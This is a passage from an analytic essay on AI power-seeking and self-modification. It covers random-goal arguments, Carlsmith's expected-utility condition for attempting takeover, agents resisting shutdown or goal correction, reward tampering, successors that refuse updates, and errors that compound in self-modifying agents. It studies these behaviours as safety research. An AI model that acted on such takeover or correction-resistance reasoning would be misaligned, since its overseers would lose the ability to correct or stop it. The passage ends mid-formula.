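The agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, while each of two others has four equally likely outcomes. The agent's expected utility for the certain act is a single random draw, but for each of the others it is the average of four draws, which has half the spread. The certain act is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. If the draws follow a normal distribution, it is the best about 40 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for each of the others. In general, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities,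 which is largest when one outcome is certain.

This bias is modest. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being best. No act in a one-off choice can have more than an even chance of being best, because it must beat every rival and it beats any single rival only half the time. Gallow also proves a lower limit on this chance, 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

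The bias works against gambling, since agents with random desires will favour a sure outcome more often than a lottery. It may also work against self-improvement, because an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. But the bias is not risk aversion, and it doesn't protect against an agent whose utility is linear in money, since such an agent's desires are far from random.

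Gallow's calculation needs exact credences, because without them the spread of an act's expected utility has no single value. An imprecise agent that compares the lowest expected utility of each act would avoid chance more often than a precise agent. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, and another leads to one of two outcomes with completely unknown odds. The lowest expected utility of the second act is the utility of its worse outcome. If the utilities of all three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the certain outcome beats the worse of the other two in two-thirds of cases. The imprecise agent would therefore pick the certain act two-thirds of the time, while a precise agent would pick it half the time.

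### Keeping desires and keeping options

Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will choose a. If it changes them, the only possible outcome is a with new desires. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of a and b it prefers, with its old desires. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn at random, the better of the two with old desires is more likely than not to beat the one with new desires, and the probability is two-thirds if all three draws come from the same distribution. The more choices the agent expects to make later, the more it stands to lose by changing its desires.

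The strength of this bias depends on the situation, and sometimes it disappears. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it will change the agent's goal to pressing a right-hand button, so the agent can keep its original goal only by never pressing the left-hand one.

Agents with random desires also tend to keep later choices open. Suppose an agent sees five prizes, one per day, and each day must either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. On the fifth day it has to take the last one. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will wait on the first day with probability 4/5. With a hundred prizes, the probability is 99/100. This bias can be much stronger than the one against chance. It affects both agents that choose a whole plan and stick to it and agents that predict their later choices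 and decide accordingly.

An agent that keeps its choices open doesn't necessarily protect its life. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

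Apart from the roulette, these examples involve only outcomes that are certain, so using a credal set would not change them. They do assume that the agent can predict its own later choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, inventing technology or improving one's own intelligence. He accepts that an agent that tends to preserve its desires might resist people who want to shut it down and change them. But such an agent may be only somewhat more likely to harm people than to do something else, and the chance of either may be tiny.

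### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney's (2025) *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree in which each strategy leads to a lottery (a set of outcomes with exact probabilities). The agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

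The table compares two options, A and B, for such an agent.

| How A gives more power than B | How likely the agent is to choose A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely than B |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Certain |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely as B |
| A extends B's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely than B |

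The second result holds because A lets the agent improve on any lottery it would choose under B by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get A instead of B.

Survival fits the first row, if we idealise a little. A dead agent can only do nothing, while a living agent can do nothing or something else. This comparison doesn't depend on exact probabilities, since a living agent that does nothing gets the same results as a dead one under every distribution in a credal set. The other comparisons are harder to extend to imprecise agents, because a strategy may not give them one definite lottery.

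Tarsney doubts that these results will often predict what real agents do, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. Option B lets the agent raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will choose A, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose B, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. So which option gives more power depends on the agent's goals.

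The ranking has a gap because Tarsney refuses to assume a single probability distribution over the agent's goals. His results must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions, just as Bewley's agent prefers a gamble only if every distribution in its credal set favours it. If we assumed one exact distribution, we could calculate how likely the agent is to choose each option, but we would need a reason to trust that distribution.

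The results are more informative about agents that could gain something close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation has a higher expected utility for any maximiser, so most agents would be willing to give up a good deal for it. In a world with many competing powers, like the present one, few agents could hope for anything similar, and the thesis would be much less informative about what they will do.

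### Can anyone establish the strong thesis?

Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of the strong thesis succeeds. A common informal defence is that developers will build AI systems whose goals differ from the ones people want. He agrees that this will probably happen to some extent, but the difference could be as small as caring slightly too much about green tea. The strong thesis requires systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. Known failures are less dramatic, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and started to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on a broader range of data. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed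 up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act if it had real power, and a system with bad goals could give the same answer.

Thorstad also rejects the argument from Turner and colleagues' theorem. Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad imagines that developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By the same reasoning, developers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same is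 admitting that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

Thorstad's deepest objection is to inferring an agent's likely goals from the number of ways its rewards could be shuffled. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are also possible, many more shuffled versions of his values favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. The number of bad goals an agent might have had is weak evidence about its actual goals if its upbringing or training reliably steered it away from the bad ones.

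The best reply to Dreamland is that Tarsney's argument for survival compares the ranges of lotteries open to an agent, not numbers of states. An agent outside Dreamland can count sheep and do other things as well, so it has the wider range however large Dreamland is. As for the shuffling, random goals can represent the ignorance of people deciding whether to release a system, rather than how the system acquired its goals. Those people don't need proof that it will seek power. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will do so would be more than enough to worry about.

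This reply deals with Dreamland, but it answers the shuffling objection only if people really are that ignorant. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to get closer to the goals of real systems by considering only goals compatible with an agent's training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it also cites Turner's warning that trained systems don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them. Theorems about random goals can't settle how far training controls a system's goals, which is an empirical question.

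### When a takeover attempt is the best option

An agent that would gain from ruling the world may still have good reasons not to try. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists what else must be true for an agent to attempt a takeover. The agent must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and a takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be of use. For example, taking over the world won't help an agent fetch a coffee within five minutes.

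The agent must then expect more from its best takeover plan than from its best peaceful alternative. Let B be the utility of the peaceful alternative and F the utility of a failed takeover. Let T be the utility of a successful one, after subtracting whatever the agent dislikes about the steps it would have to take. If s is its credence in success, an agent that maximises expected utility attempts a takeover only if

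s × T + (1 − s) × F > B

Bostrom imagined an AI system that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. Suppose it is already 99.9 per cent sure that the paperclip exists, and a successful takeover would make it completely sure. Then the value of not trying (B) is 0.999 and the value of a successful takeover (T) is 1. If people would destroy the paperclip after a failed attempt, the value of failure (F) is 0, and the system should try only if its credence in success is above 0.999. Carlsmith likewise points out that even a 1 per cent chance of losing the paperclip makes the plan look much less attractive.

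He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that systems will be so powerful that they could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure and avoid any method it disliked. For a weaker system, the details of its goals matter much more. The only takeover open to it might leave a ruined world that it doesn't want, or might require it to deceive or kill people, which its training may have made it unwilling to do. Developers can also raise B, for example by paying a risk-averse system to cooperate, as Thornley and MacAskill propose.

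Readers of Carlsmith's post disagree about how large B would be. One argues that even a system with strange values could get most of what it wants through work and trade, without the losses and danger of a war. Another expects such systems to share so few of our values that they would value almost nothing in any peaceful alternative.

The condition uses an exact credence in success, and how much this matters depends on the agent's power. Suppose T is 100, B is 70 and F is 0, so the agent needs a credence above 0.7. If an imprecise agent's credences run from 0.6 to 0.9, the choice is unsettled, because only some of the distributions in its credal set favour the attempt. If a more powerful agent's credences run from 0.95 to 0.99, every distribution in its credal set favours the attempt. An agent whose goals reach far into the future may also have no exact value for T or B, and then even near-certainty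 of success might not settle the choice.

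## Self-modification by a perfect maximiser

In Gallow's model, agents with random desires tend to keep those desires, though the tendency is often slight. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent maximising expected utility will almost never change its own goals, because a future self with other goals would serve the present ones badly. The two conclusions differ because Gallow's agents may care about anything, including which desires they have, while Omohundro's typical agent cares about something in the outside world, such as winning at chess. If Omohundro is right, a perfect maximiser has a strong reason not to replace its goal, which is a very extreme action because the agent will usually have no wish to bring the old goal back.

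### The argument for keeping a goal

Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and in a conference talk based on it, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Similarly, a robot that wants to win at chess would resist anyone who tried to make it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

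The same robot has good reason to change other parts of itself. A faster algorithm would improve all its future play, but a mistake that altered its goal would spoil it. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He doubts that developers could prevent self-improvement just by forbidding it. For example, a system with a built-in aversion to editing its own code might build a second program to do the work instead.

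He also allows for three exceptions. The first is an agent whose utility function rewards having a different utility function. The second is an agent that deletes part of its utility function to save storage space. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms itself, and shows this desire to its enemies to deter them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather have its goals partly changed than be destroyed. In all these cases the agent changes its goal because its present goal favours the change.

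The argument assumes that the agent foresees what its future self will do and judges that future by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled self-modification mathematically and showed what happens when either assumption fails.

### Actions that choose the next policy

In this model, an agent acts, its environment responds with an observation, and the agent acts again. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Learning from experience doesn't count as self-modification, because a single policy already determines how the agent responds to new evidence.

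What is new is that every action has two parts:

action at step t = (move at step t, policy for step t + 1)

Each action combines a move, which affects the world, with a choice of policy, which determines how the agent will choose its next action. An agent that selects its current policy again leaves itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues intend the model to cover events such as a robot patching its own code or a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock. In a second version of the model, the action selects the agent's next utility function instead, which then determines its later choices.

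The agent has precise probabilities, assigning an exact probability to each observation after each history. Its utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and it discounts later utilities by a factor of γ per step. Its total discounted utility therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which rules out the unlimited prizes that make fanatical gambles attractive.

### Three agents and a chess program

Everitt and colleagues use the example of an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its original utility is this reward. The agent then discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain command.

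Whether the agent uses the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to be following then. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a steady utility of 1 per step has a discounted total of 10. Suppose also that the agent's present policy averages 0.6 per step, and that a successor with no interest in winning would average 0.1.

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy expected to act | Value of keeping the goal | Value of using the command |
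|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Present or new | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | New | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent assigns maximum utility to every future step, because its new utility function will. The ignorant agent judges by chess results but expects to go on playing as it does now, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic agent also judges by chess results, but foresees that its successor will play carelessly. It expects 0.6 from the present move and 0.1 from each later one, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5.

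Theorem 14 in the paper generalises the hedonistic case. No utility function in the model can return more than 1 at any step, so a hedonistic agent in any environment achieves the highest possible total by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. This is still optimal if the agent correctly predicts how its new policy will act, so it may make the change even when it foresees that it will then lose every game.

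After rewriting its utility function, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues consider this the worst outcome, but they also allow for harmless ones in which the agent doesn't mind being switched off. The outcome depends largely on whether the new function gives the same perfect score to a future in which the agent no longer exists.

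Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to any two policies that make the same moves but install different successors at some step. Some of its optimal policies therefore install a disastrous successor. An agent can make this mistake even if its model of the world includes the possibility of self-modification, as long as its calculation of value leaves out how self-modification would change its later choices.

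### Why the realistic agent makes only harmless changes

By Theorem 16, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only make modifications that lose no value by its original utility function. At every step it actually reaches, its current policy chooses an action as good, by that function, as the one its original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal because the agent starts with an optimal policy. Suppose that the agent's policy at some later step still chooses optimally by the original standard, and that it installs a successor that would blunder after one particular reply from the opponent. The agent could have made the same move and installed its original policy instead, which would do strictly better after that reply and at least as well after every other.

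The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing the original policy would have had a strictly higher expected utility. But then the agent didn't choose optimally, which contradicts the supposition. Its successor must therefore also choose optimally, and the same reasoning applies to every later successor.

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proved that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. This result is much weaker than Theorem 16, because it also holds for ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that ruin them. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. It doesn't cover situations that the agent's own choices never lead to. A later policy might act terribly in such a situation, since this wouldn't lower the agent's expected value.

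### Does rationality require judging by the present goal?

The realistic agent keeps its goal because its designers made it judge the future by its present utility function. Some philosophers deny that rationality alone requires an agent to keep its goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, but argue that giving up the goal isn't irrational. In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. On their view, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

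A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that the wall won't be blue unless she keeps wanting it to be. Southan and his co-authors answer that the goal itself is a special kind of means, because someone who gives up a goal fails to achieve it only after it has stopped being theirs.

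The critic seems to be right about expected-utility maximisers. A utility function ranks whole futures at the moment of choice, and if Marian's ranks a blue wall above a half-painted one whatever she later wants, she should press the button. Southan and his co-authors use a looser idea of a goal, as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Such a goal needn't rank futures in which the agent has stopped intending it. One commenter notes that if we make an agent with this kind of goal add up its satisfaction with each moment by the goal it has at that moment, it will want to rewrite itself at once to have a very easy goal, which makes it the hedonistic agent again. The objection therefore doesn't refute Theorem 16, but it shows that the theorem depends on a particular way of having goals.

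### Assumptions behind the theorem

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification to itself at any time. They deliberately give it more power than real systems have, because an agent that won't harm itself when it has every opportunity also won't when it has fewer. However, the model leaves out changes that people make to the agent.

A less realistic assumption is that the agent knows exactly which policy each action will install. In practice, a rewrite may contain a bug, and an unfamiliar action may have side effects on the agent's hardware. Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step. The agent would then have to learn how its actions change it.

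They also assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on its self-modifications. Two histories with the same moves and observations count as equally good whatever modifications the agent made, and the environment responds to both in the same way. This assumption excludes Shulman's case of deterrence. Suppose that an agent has resources worth 10 and an enemy will take half of them unless it sees that the agent is bound to retaliate. If retaliation would use up more resources than it recovered, the agent won't retaliate under its present policy. Because the enemy can read its program, a realistic agent can protect all 10 by installing a successor that would retaliate. The agent therefore serves its original goal better by changing its goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise notes that goal preservation can fail when other agents' actions depend on the agent's goals.

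The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with what the agent observes. The chess agent's utility is its reward. A realistic version would therefore refuse to change its utility function, but it might still hack the chess program to send a reward of 1 after every move. Omohundro makes a related point about a robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is a high number in the register, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, but it won't do this if its goal is to win actual games.

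*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a reward-seeking system to a grizzly bear that performs tricks for fish until it realises it can take the fish. It argues that such a system would also try to stop people from switching it off, because that would end its rewards. According to *The Veto Variable*, Everitt and other colleagues later designed agents with no incentive to tamper with the reward process. One such agent assesses possible futures by its current reward function, much as the realistic agent uses its current utility function.

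Finally, Theorem 16 assumes exact optimisation. In the proof, the agent rejects any successor that is worse, even slightly, but an agent that makes small errors may not notice a small difference.

### Improvements and the Gödel machine

Theorem 16 doesn't rule out rewrites that make an agent more efficient. Everitt and colleagues could have given the agent a utility function that penalises all self-modification, but they point out that some changes are useful, such as a faster program that makes essentially the same choices. It would be hard to write a utility function that allowed only those changes. A realistic agent doesn't need such a utility function, because it can accept any successor that serves its original goal equally well.

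The theorem also doesn't explain why an agent would seek improvements. The agent in the model already chooses perfectly, and its computation takes no time or other resources, so a faster program is no better than the one it has. A real program can improve its choices, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumption of perfect choice.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber 2003) describes a program designed for this situation. The program starts with an ordinary, imperfect method of solving problems and a routine that searches for mathematical proofs. It contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its utility function and the known properties of its environment. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the program as it is.

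If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. It therefore doesn't make the first small improvement it finds if waiting would be worth more. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite it makes is the best choice in this sense, provided that its axioms are consistent. The machine's proof that a rewrite is worthwhile must also account for all the later rewrites that the rewrite makes possible. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that doing so has higher expected utility under the old one.

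The proof requirement makes the machine miss some useful rewrites. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so this would happen even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss rewrites whose usefulness takes too long to prove.

The proof requirement doesn't make the machine averse to risk. In the usual version, its utility is an expected value, so it needs to prove only that a rewrite is better on average. In the earlier choice between a certain 60 and a rewrite worth 65 on average, it would choose the rewrite despite the risk of ending up with 0, provided that its axioms implied those figures. Schmidhuber notes that a designer could instead choose a utility function based on worst-case performance. The machine would then keep its current program, because the rewrite's worst outcome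 is 0.

### Why the same agent resists correction

A realistic agent protects its original utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it. Suppose the designers want the chess agent to spend half its time on checkers. With the earlier figures, its chess results would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 per step after the present move. Accepting the correction is worth 0.6 + 2.7 = 3.3 by the agent's original goal, while keeping that goal is worth 6. The agent would therefore give up anything worth less than 2.7 to prevent the change.

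The chess agent would accept the correction if the only alternative was being shut down after the present move, which is worth just 0.6. Omohundro describes this kind of exception for defeated systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. For example, the chess agent might prefer to accept the correction if it also cared enough about its designers' wishes, but the designers would have had to give it that concern from the start.

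Everitt and colleagues describe two further conflicts. Designers may want an agent to learn what people value and to replace its utility function as it learns. A realistic agent would rather turn the learning off, because each replacement makes its future self pursue its present utility function less well. Designers may also make an agent try unfamiliar actions to learn how the world works. If the agent expects this exploration to lower its utility, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

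*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that let an agent accept updates without rewarding it for provoking them. To test a goal, we can suppose that changing it could never bring the agent more value than keeping it. If the agent's best actions are then different, the original goal gave it an incentive to tamper. The paper also calls for goals that are recursively corrigible, meaning that any new agents they encourage the agent to create must accept updates too. Otherwise, the agent could accept every correction to itself while building a successor that refused them.

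### The part that exact credences play

Everitt and colleagues' three agents all have exact credences and maximise a form of expected value. One rewrites its goal at the first opportunity, one is indifferent to doing so, and one makes only harmless changes. Having exact credences therefore isn't enough to make an agent rewrite itself.

Imprecision would not protect the hedonistic or the ignorant agent either. A utility function that always returns 1 gives a perfect total under every probability distribution, so a hedonistic agent with a credal set would also install it. An ignorant agent would still see no difference between successors under any distribution in its set. The realistic chess agent would still refuse the command if its present policy did better than a careless successor's under every distribution in its set. Theorem 16's general result about realistic agents is harder to extend,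 because its proof starts from a policy that is optimal under one distribution, and an agent with a credal set may have no policy that is optimal under all of them.

An exact credence matters more when an imperfect agent could improve itself with a rewrite, because the credence determines whether the gamble is worth taking. But some rewrites can be justified without one. Schmidhuber points out that his machine has to prove only which option is better, not how good either one is. It might prove that doubling the speed of a routine is worth the brief effort of rewriting it, whatever the exact utility of the extra speed. If the proof holds for every distribution in an agent's credal set, the agent has as good a reason to make the change as a precise agent would.

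## What limited reasoning changes

A perfect maximiser makes only harmless changes to itself (Theorem 16). No real agent maximises perfectly, because calculating exact expected utilities takes more knowledge and computing time than any agent has. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that even a small error in reasoning can grow as the agent repeatedly rewrites itself, until it loses everything it could still have gained.

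### Good enough choices and the best available program

The American economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s. He argued that people lack the information and mental capacity to compare every option, so they search until they find one that is good enough and take it. He called this satisficing. For example, someone selling a house may accept the first offer above $300,000 without estimating how high later offers might go.

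Simon described how limited agents choose, while Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, asked what a designer of such agents should aim for. They rejected perfect rationality as the goal because no machine can achieve it, and proposed bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better in its environment.

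Suppose a machine has one second for each decision. One program calculates every expected utility exactly but takes ten seconds, so it always answers too late. Another uses a rule of thumb and gets 80 per cent of the attainable utility. If no other program for that machine does better, the second program is bounded-optimal, even though it often picks an inferior action.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that to meet this standard, the designer has to know which problems the agent will face, and that even then finding the best program is usually too hard. An agent that rewrites itself is its own designer, so it has both difficulties, and it must choose its next program using the limited reasoning of its present one.

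### Four small imperfections

Tětek and colleagues use the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which every action includes choosing the agent's next policy. They consider four ways an agent can fall short of perfect rationality.

- Near-optimal choice: the agent's action has an expected utility at most ε below that of the best one.
- A slightly wrong utility function: the utility it assigns at each step differs from the correct one by at most ε.
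- Slightly wrong beliefs: after any history and action, its probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most ε.
- A wrong discount factor: the agent's discount factor is lower than the correct one, so it cares too little about the future.

The table shows the most that an agent can lose through each imperfection if it has an error of 0.01 and the correct discount factor is 0.99. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no loss can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. γ is the agent's discount factor, γ* is the correct one, and k is the number of steps over which the agent's discounting halves the value of a reward.

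| Imperfection | Upper limit on the loss | With an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal choice | ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 459, 100 from about step 918 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 99.5 |
| Wrong discount factor | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*) | About 42, if the agent uses 0.98 |

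Of the four limits on loss, only the one for near-optimal choice grows with time. An agent with all four imperfections loses at most the sum of the four limits.

### How a small tolerance becomes a large loss

The proof for near-optimal choice takes only a few lines. Let d be the expected loss at step t, meaning how much less the agent can expect from then on than if it had its original policy back. The agent could have made all the same moves before step t and then reinstalled its original policy. Because a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times as much at the start, that plan would have been better at the start by d × γ^(t−1). But the agent's choice at the start was within ε of the best one, so

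d × γ^(t−1) ≤ ε, and therefore d ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

If ε is zero, d is zero too, which gives Everitt and colleagues' result for perfect maximisers. If ε is 0.01, the agent can install a successor that will lose 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, because the successor acts one step later. That successor can install one that will lose slightly more, and the permitted loss doubles about every 69 steps.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can lose almost as much as the limit allows. In their example, the agent gets a utility of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and it installs a new policy at every step. With the figures above, the agent takes the right action for the first 917 steps and the wrong one at every later step. Discounted to the first step, the loss is just under 0.01, so the agent's first choice is near-optimal. Measured from step 918, the loss is 100, which is everything the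 agent could still have earned.

The limit applies only to the average loss, and an unlucky agent can lose everything much sooner. Suppose a successor works perfectly unless the agent makes a particular observation, which has a probability of one in 10,000. If the agent does make it, the successor gets nothing from then on. Installing this successor lowers expected utility by slightly less than 0.01, so a near-optimal agent may install it and lose everything at its second step.

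Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can lose at most 10, and a tolerance of 0.01 permits a loss of that size by about step 67.

If the discount factor reflects how much people care about the future, none of this should worry them, because the agent never loses more than 0.01 as judged from the start. But the result matters if designers use a discount factor only because long-term planning is too hard to compute, and want the agent to work as well in its tenth year as in its first.

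A fixed policy that is within 0.01 of the best in every possible situation can never lose more than 0.01. A fixed program that made 917 good moves and then failed for ever could be within 0.01 of the best at the start, but it would not meet that standard at step 918. A self-modifying agent can begin with a policy that meets the standard in every situation and still collapse, because the standard doesn't bind the policies that come later. In the example, the first policy would be near-optimal whenever the agent used it. If every successor also had to meet the standard, the loss would stay at 0.01.

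### Constant losses can be nearly total

An agent with a wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or a wrong discount factor still maximises perfectly by its own standards. Theorem 16 therefore applies to it, and its successors do as well by those standards as it would have done. So its losses don't grow, but they may be enormous from the start.

Tětek and colleagues' example for wrong beliefs is like the case of a machine that earns 1 per step until its first fault and nothing afterwards. One way of running it never causes a fault, and the other has a 2 per cent chance of causing one at each step. The agent thinks both have a 1 per cent chance, so it may choose the faulty method, which earns about 33 of the possible 100. An error of one percentage point about the next step becomes a serious error about the long run, because the faulty method has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps.

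Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of 0.98 where 0.99 is correct. It gives the first 34 steps about as much weight as all later steps together. It may therefore choose a plan that earns 1 per step for 34 steps and then nothing over one that earns nothing for 34 steps and then 1 per step forever. Under the correct discount factor, the first plan is worth about 29 and the second about 71.

The agent with the faulty machine can go wrong even though its credences are precise and it correctly maximises expected utility with them. A credal set wide enough to include the true probabilities would at least represent the difference between the two methods, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on its decision rule.

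### How pessimistic is the analysis?

All these limits describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues studied it to find out whether anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a powerful system, and they note that their results don't imply that every such agent will do so badly. They also calculated average losses for errors that fall at random in either direction. In an environment similar to the faulty machine, an error of 0.01 in beliefs causes an average loss of about 11. In their example of random errors in the utility function, the average loss is 0.5. They offer no such calculation for near-optimal choice, the only imperfection whose effects can grow.

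Tětek and colleagues' model sets a strict upper limit on the error at each step. They expect the analysis to be quite different for an agent that usually makes tiny errors but occasionally makes a large one, as a real agent might. The model otherwise keeps Everitt and colleagues' assumptions about self-modification, including that the agent can change itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues suspect other realistic models would also show exponential decline over long periods, but haven't proved this.

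The model also doesn't let an agent take its own unreliability into account, which matters for predicting whether limited agents will take drastic steps. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew about its errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. They leave the question open because in their model any reasoning about errors could itself contain errors. Statisticians have studied a simpler version, in which the agent makes a single choice and knows roughly how large its errors are.

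### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent's estimate of each option is right on average. If it takes the option with the highest estimate, it will still tend to overrate the option it takes, because a high estimate is often partly due to luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

The table shows how large the effect is if all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.

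| Number of options | Average amount by which the agent overrates its choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The effect also occurs when some options are better than others. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is actually best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. The agent therefore overrates A by at least as much as it overrates B. Since its estimate of B is correct on average, its estimate of A is on average either correct or too high.

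The effect can lead an agent to change itself. Suppose an agent knows that its present program is worth 60, and that every rewrite it can think of is really worth 58. It estimates each rewrite's value with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. If it considers 10 rewrites, the best one will look worth about 59.5 on average, so it will usually keep its program. If it considers 1,000, the best one will look worth about 61.2 on average, so it will usually rewrite itself and lose 2. Using extra computing power to find more candidates can therefore make an agent more likely to rewrite itself and leave it worse off, unless it also uses extra power to check them.

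The effect is weaker if the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. The second figure comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had produced 0.22 in their original paper. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If the agent bases every estimate on the same mistaken assumption, it may misjudge all the options by the same amount and still rank them correctly.

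### When doubt reverses a choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value instead of as the value itself. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the value of such options before it analyses any of them, and updates it on the estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted value is

prior mean + V/(V + E) × (estimate − prior mean)

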